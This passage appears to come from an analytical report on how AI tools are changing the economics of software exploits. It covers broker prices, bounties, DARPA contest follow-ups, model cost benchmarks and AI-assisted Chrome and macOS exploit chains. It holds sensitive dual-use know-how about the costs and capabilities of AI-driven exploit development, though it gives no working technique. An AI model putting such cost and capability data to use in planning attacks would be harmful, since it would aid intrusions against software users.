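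Vlcek accepts that the boundary moves but thinks each improvement in AI exposes flaws that were previously out of reach. That would keep rare flaws valuable as a group without protecting the owner of any particular one. A buyer might pay more per year of access but expect fewer years.

AI tools can also find serious bugs. A Google analysis reported by Kovacs (2026, *Google*) found that AI-discovered flaws are more likely to enable remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Vlcek could still be right, because a dangerous flaw can be easy for everyone to find.

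### How the effects combine

The table extends the invented example to a buyer who wants seven years of continuous access. It assumes that depletion doubles the value of a year of access by removing other ways in.

| Assumed change | Value per year | Life of each exploit | Ceiling per exploit | Exploits needed | Total ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | 7 years | $7 million | 1 | $7 million |
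| More collisions | $1 million | 1 year | $1 million | 7 | $7 million |
| Depletion | $2 million | 7 years | $14 million | 1 | $14 million |
| Both | $2 million | 1 year | $2 million | 7 | $14 million |

When collisions increase, the most a buyer would pay for one exploit falls by 86 percent, but the most they would spend over seven years stays the same. Exploits could therefore get cheaper without the trade shrinking. If depletion also occurs, total spending could double even though each exploit sells for far less than before. A year's access would have to become seven times as valuable for a buyer to still pay up to $7 million for an exploit that lasts one year.

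Replacement demand affects how far below its ceiling the price of one exploit settles, but not the ceiling itself. If sellers can't produce seven exploits in seven years, buyers will bid up the price of the few on offer. If AI lets many sellers produce them easily, the price will fall towards the cost of making one. Pesoli and colleagues expect both to happen in different parts of the market, with unverified bug reports becoming cheaper while reliable exploit chains remain a separate and expensive product.

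## Evidence since the final on exploits and prices

After the final, DARPA paid the seven teams to try their systems on software that nobody had prepared for a contest. It set aside $1.4 million and offered each team up to $10,000 per project for finding and fixing flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the end of this phase in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 open-source and commercial projects and earned $830,000. That is $10,000 in prize money per flaw, which doesn't show what the teams spent.

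Some of these projects were closer to what brokers buy than anything in the final. The teams found flaws in Android and Linux, and Theori's system has also found some in XNU, the core of the iPhone's operating system. But even flaws in these products may be of little use to a spy. The ones 42-b3yond-6ug found in the Linux kernel could have let attackers cripple devices, which doesn't help someone who wants to read a target's messages.

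The teams had to adapt their systems for this work. The systems had produced data for the contest's scoring program, but maintainers need reports they can read. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine medical devices, whose built-in software usually comes without source code. Exploit developers also lack source code when they study the closed parts of a phone.

Chin and colleagues adapted Atlantis, the winning system, to run outside the contest. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects. OSS-Fuzz covers all eight, so continuous fuzzing had a chance to find the bugs first.

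These finds are a small part of a much larger increase. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures of flaws doubled in 2026. 程 cites a forecast of 66,000 publicly catalogued flaws for the year, 46 percent more than forecasters first expected.

### A rerun of the final with newer models

OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*, a rerun of part of the final, gives a better idea of cost. It tested five general coding agents on finding and fixing 51 of the contest's flaws. Each agent had three attempts per task, with up to $30 of model spending per attempt and eight hours for the search.

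| Model | Flaws found (of 51) | Model cost per attempt | Model cost per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | $10.91 | $36 |
| GLM-5.1 | 43 | $2.11 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31 | $1.77 | $8.70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | $1.26 | $6.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | $1.09 | $7.30 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes three attempts at each of the 51 flaws and includes the failed ones. In the final, Team Atlanta spent about $680 on language models for each flaw it proved, and Theori about $340. Those figures include patching, but patching added only about a dollar per attempt in the rerun. 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing and spent about $27 on models per flaw, but its main expense was cloud computing, which the table leaves out.

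GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware, found almost as many flaws as Opus at about a fifth of the cost per flaw. An attacker would therefore not need an account with a leading AI company to search this cheaply.

Memorization may explain some of these results. The organizers based most of the planted flaws on publicly known ones. DARPA had also promised to release the contest's code and data, as Chin notes in a 2026 talk, and the teams' systems were public months before Opus 4.6 came out. OpenSSF does not report checking whether the models had seen the flaws in training.

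Opus found 244 of the full benchmark's 304 flaws at $17.07 per attempt, while fuzzing alone found 80. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), Team Atlanta wrote some of the challenges. A model is less likely to have seen those, but OpenSSF does not give separate results for them.

In Xint's V8 test, a model eventually found a Chrome flaw in 13 minutes for $4.24. This problem affects the test less, because the company says the flaw was not in the models' training data. But the test covered only finding the flaw, and a broker would want an exploit for it.

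### Exploits for patched flaws

Most public experiments in exploit writing use N-days, which are easier to work with because the patch shows where the flaw is and often how to trigger it. The results still show how well a model can turn a crash into control of the program, the step that AIxCC left out.

In early 2026 that ability was limited. Anthropic described an exploit that Claude had written for a patched browser flaw. The exploit worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections, and Claude was not yet writing full exploit chains.

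A few months later Mohan Pedhapati, chief technology officer of the security firm Hacktron, used Claude Opus to build a working exploit chain against an outdated version of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, bundled with the chat program Discord. According to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*, this took about a week, $2,283 in model charges and 20 hours of his guidance. At an assumed $150 an hour, his time would have cost $3,000, more than the model charges.

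Pedhapati ran a similar test in July with newer models and needed to help less. His *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra wrote an exploit for the renderer, the part of Chrome that processes web pages, with "limited nudges". It was the only one of three model configurations to succeed, and the test used about 2.1 billion tokens (the units of text that models process), according to Hacktron's *Security research & insights*. A cost estimate for such an exploit should include the two failures. Hacktron also works for OpenAI, finding flaws in its systems.

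The lowest reported costs come from Anyday Security, a company that sells defensive tools. Its paper *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3, given the patches and advisories for hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and Linux, produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 of them. Anyday does not say how many of these became working exploits, but it puts the median cost of a working exploit at $25.42 and describes one that gave full control of a Linux machine and cost $48.65. If such results hold up, N-days will become cheaper substitutes for zero-days.

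### Chains built from new flaws

Brokers pay most for chains of zero-days, and by mid-2026 small teams were building some with AI. The security firm Calif combined two flaws in macOS to take full control of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. 程 reports that a team of three did this in five days using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The exploit got past Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defence Apple had spent five years developing. But it works only for someone who can already run a program on the Mac, so a remote attacker would need another exploit first.

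Calif also built a Chrome exploit chain that uses five flaws, with help from several AI models. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that this took three months of part-time work and produced a reliable exploit in early June.

Another security firm, XBOW, built a Chrome exploit chain much faster. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt built it in six days in August by directing agents that ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The chain used three zero-days to run code on a Windows computer as soon as the user opened a web page. XBOW put the AI charges at about $40,000, and Google paid $250,000 for the report.

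The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote the first drafts of the exploit. People chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to combine. XBOW had been working towards this since January and spent two months on its first Chrome chain, but the $40,000 covers only the last six days.

XBOW also ran into a collision, as one version of the chain relied on a bug that Google already knew about. XBOW could keep the chain working only because it had prepared spare parts, and a seller without a spare would have had nothing to deliver.

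Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain. Assuming a salary of $300,000 a year per person, that is $600,000 to $900,000. His six days would cost about $6,000 at the same rate. Even with the AI charges added, the total is less than a tenth of the team's salaries, not counting the earlier preparation.

This chain closely resembles a full Chrome chain on desktop computers, for which the broker Crowdfense offers $1.5 million. That figure comes from *Edge Under Siege*, a survey of exploit prices by TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security arm. Even if the preparation cost several times as much as the final six days, an experienced team could now make such a chain for far less than the advertised price. In the price model, the seller's floor has dropped. Whether the price also drops depends on how many other teams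 can do the same and how long buyers expect the chain to keep working.

Neither XBOW's chain nor Calif's was for a phone, and the largest offers are for zero-click phone chains, which are harder to build.

### Brokers' offers before and after the final

The table compares prices for similar targets before and after August 2025. It includes prizes from Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into fully updated products and the organizers report the flaws to the manufacturers.

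| Buyer and target | Before August 2025 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense, iPhone | $5–7 million (2024) | $5–7 million (early 2026) |
| Crowdfense, Android | up to $5 million (2024) | $5 million (early 2026) |
| Crowdfense, Safari | up to $3.5 million (2024) | $2.5–3.5 million (early 2026) |
| Crowdfense, Chrome on phones | up to $3 million (2024) | $2–3 million (early 2026) |
| Apple, top bounty before bonuses | $1 million | $2 million (from October 2025) |
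| Google, top Chrome bounty | $250,000 (2025) | $250,000 (2026) |
| Pwn2Own, phone exploit | $250,000 (2023) | $300,000 (October 2026) |

The Crowdfense figures match because they come from the same list of offers, which Pesoli and colleagues cite as reported in 2024 and TrendAI found still posted in early 2026. The list may be unchanged because prices were stable, or because Crowdfense negotiates every deal in private and sees no need to update its website. TrendAI's survey also predates the Chrome chains that Calif and XBOW completed, so it cannot show whether those chains affected prices.

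Vlcek's main evidence that exploits are becoming more valuable is a rise in the highest advertised price, from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and between $7 million and $9 million today. Vlcek does not name the brokers and gives a target only for the $9 million price, which is for a zero-click chain against a modern smartphone. The $2.5 million matches the last price that the broker Zerodium published for a zero-click Android chain. The $7 million and $9 million match Crowdfense's 2024 offers for an iPhone chain and a chain delivered by text message, respectively.

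The series therefore switches between brokers and products, and its latest figures are at least a year older than the AIxCC final. It also leaves out the $20 million ceiling that Ellis cites. Advertised prices rose a great deal between 2019 and 2024. Zerodium's last price for a zero-click iPhone chain was $2 million, less than half of what Crowdfense later offered. But that rise came before the AI tools of 2025 and 2026, so it can't show how the market responded to them.

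Advertised maximums could also stay high while actual prices fell. Brokers publish high prices partly to attract researchers, and can still bargain hard once they have seen the exploit. ForkLog reports that an executive at a US defence contractor stole eight exploits and sold them to Operation Zero for $1.3 million. This case is probably the source of the average of about $162,000 per exploit that Ellis cites. That average may be low because a thief might accept less than a legitimate seller would.

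Politics can also affect prices. Operation Zero advertised up to $4 million for a Telegram exploit in March 2025, and the United States sanctioned the company in February 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Any later change in its offers might be due to the sanctions.

### The effect of stronger defences

Prices for phone exploits could rise even if AI makes finding vulnerabilities much cheaper, because phone makers keep adding defences. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the trade who attributed price increases up to 2024 to exploits becoming more complex and taking longer to develop. Apple announced a new defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, in September 2025, a month after DARPA announced the contest results. A higher price for iPhone exploits since then could reflect that defence, and a steady price could mean that stronger defences had offset cheaper discovery.

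*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that spyware vendors have lengthened their exploit chains to get past newer protections. It counts 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Use of zero-days had therefore not surged by the end of 2025, although the count misses undetected attacks and ends before the exploit-building results of 2026.

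Exploit prices may fall sooner for firewalls and routers than for phones. Firewalls and routers have fewer layers of defence, so finding a flaw probably makes up a larger share of an exploit's cost. Crowdfense offers about $100,000 for an exploit that takes over a Cisco or Fortinet device, and TrendAI considers such exploits underpriced for the access they give. Lower prices for them on a new broker list would be better evidence on whether flaws have become cheaper to find than another unchanged iPhone offer.

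### Bounties and contest prizes

Bounties are easier to date than broker prices because software makers announce them. Apple doubled its top award to $2 million on 10 October 2025, two months after the contest results. iClarified's *Apple Doubles Top Security Bounty to $2 Million to Combat Mercenary Spyware* (2025) reports Apple's explanation that its defences had made working exploits harder and more expensive to develop, so the increase is weak evidence about AI's effect on exploit prices.

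d'Antoine wrote in August 2026 that Apple had announced a pause in its bounty programme, which would suggest that reports had lost their value to the company. In fact Apple limited how many open reports each researcher could have, and researchers can ask for a higher limit, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). The top reward did not change. Apple does have a 180-day pause, but it applies to individual researchers who repeatedly submit AI findings without checking them, as eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* explains.

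Google's highest Chrome reward has not changed either. Google paid $250,000 for a flaw that a researcher reported in April 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*, and the same amount for XBOW's chain. Google sets this figure in its rules, so it would not fall automatically if chains became easier to build. At Pwn2Own in October 2026, three teams broke into Google's Pixel 10 phone on the same day, and one won $300,000, The Hacker News reports. The contest's organizers also set the prizes in advance.

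Rewards for more ordinary bug reports have started to fall. GitHub, the code-hosting company, sharply cut its public bounties in July 2026 and opened a separate programme for invited researchers, and the cloud-software project Nextcloud suspended its bounties in April, according to 程. This fits the prediction that easily found bugs will lose value while the best work holds its value, but a flood of false reports could also explain both decisions.

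### Listings on criminal forums

The most recent market data covers sales between criminals. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of exploit advertisements on underground forums between January and October 2026. Exploits for Microsoft products made up 32 percent of the advertisements, and exploits for WordPress, mostly its plugins, made up 15 percent. Some deals closed in less than six hours.

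All of these advertisements appeared after the final, so the study has no earlier prices for comparison. It also covers a different market from the one where brokers sell phone exploit chains to governments. BI.ZONE relied on the sellers' descriptions, and only a quarter of the sellers claimed that their exploits worked on current versions of the software.

According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77 percent of the flaws that cybercriminals had put up for sale still had no public description at the time of the study. Some of these flaws may never have existed, but if the sellers were honest, many flaws stayed out of public view even as AI searches multiplied, which would count against a sharp rise in collisions.
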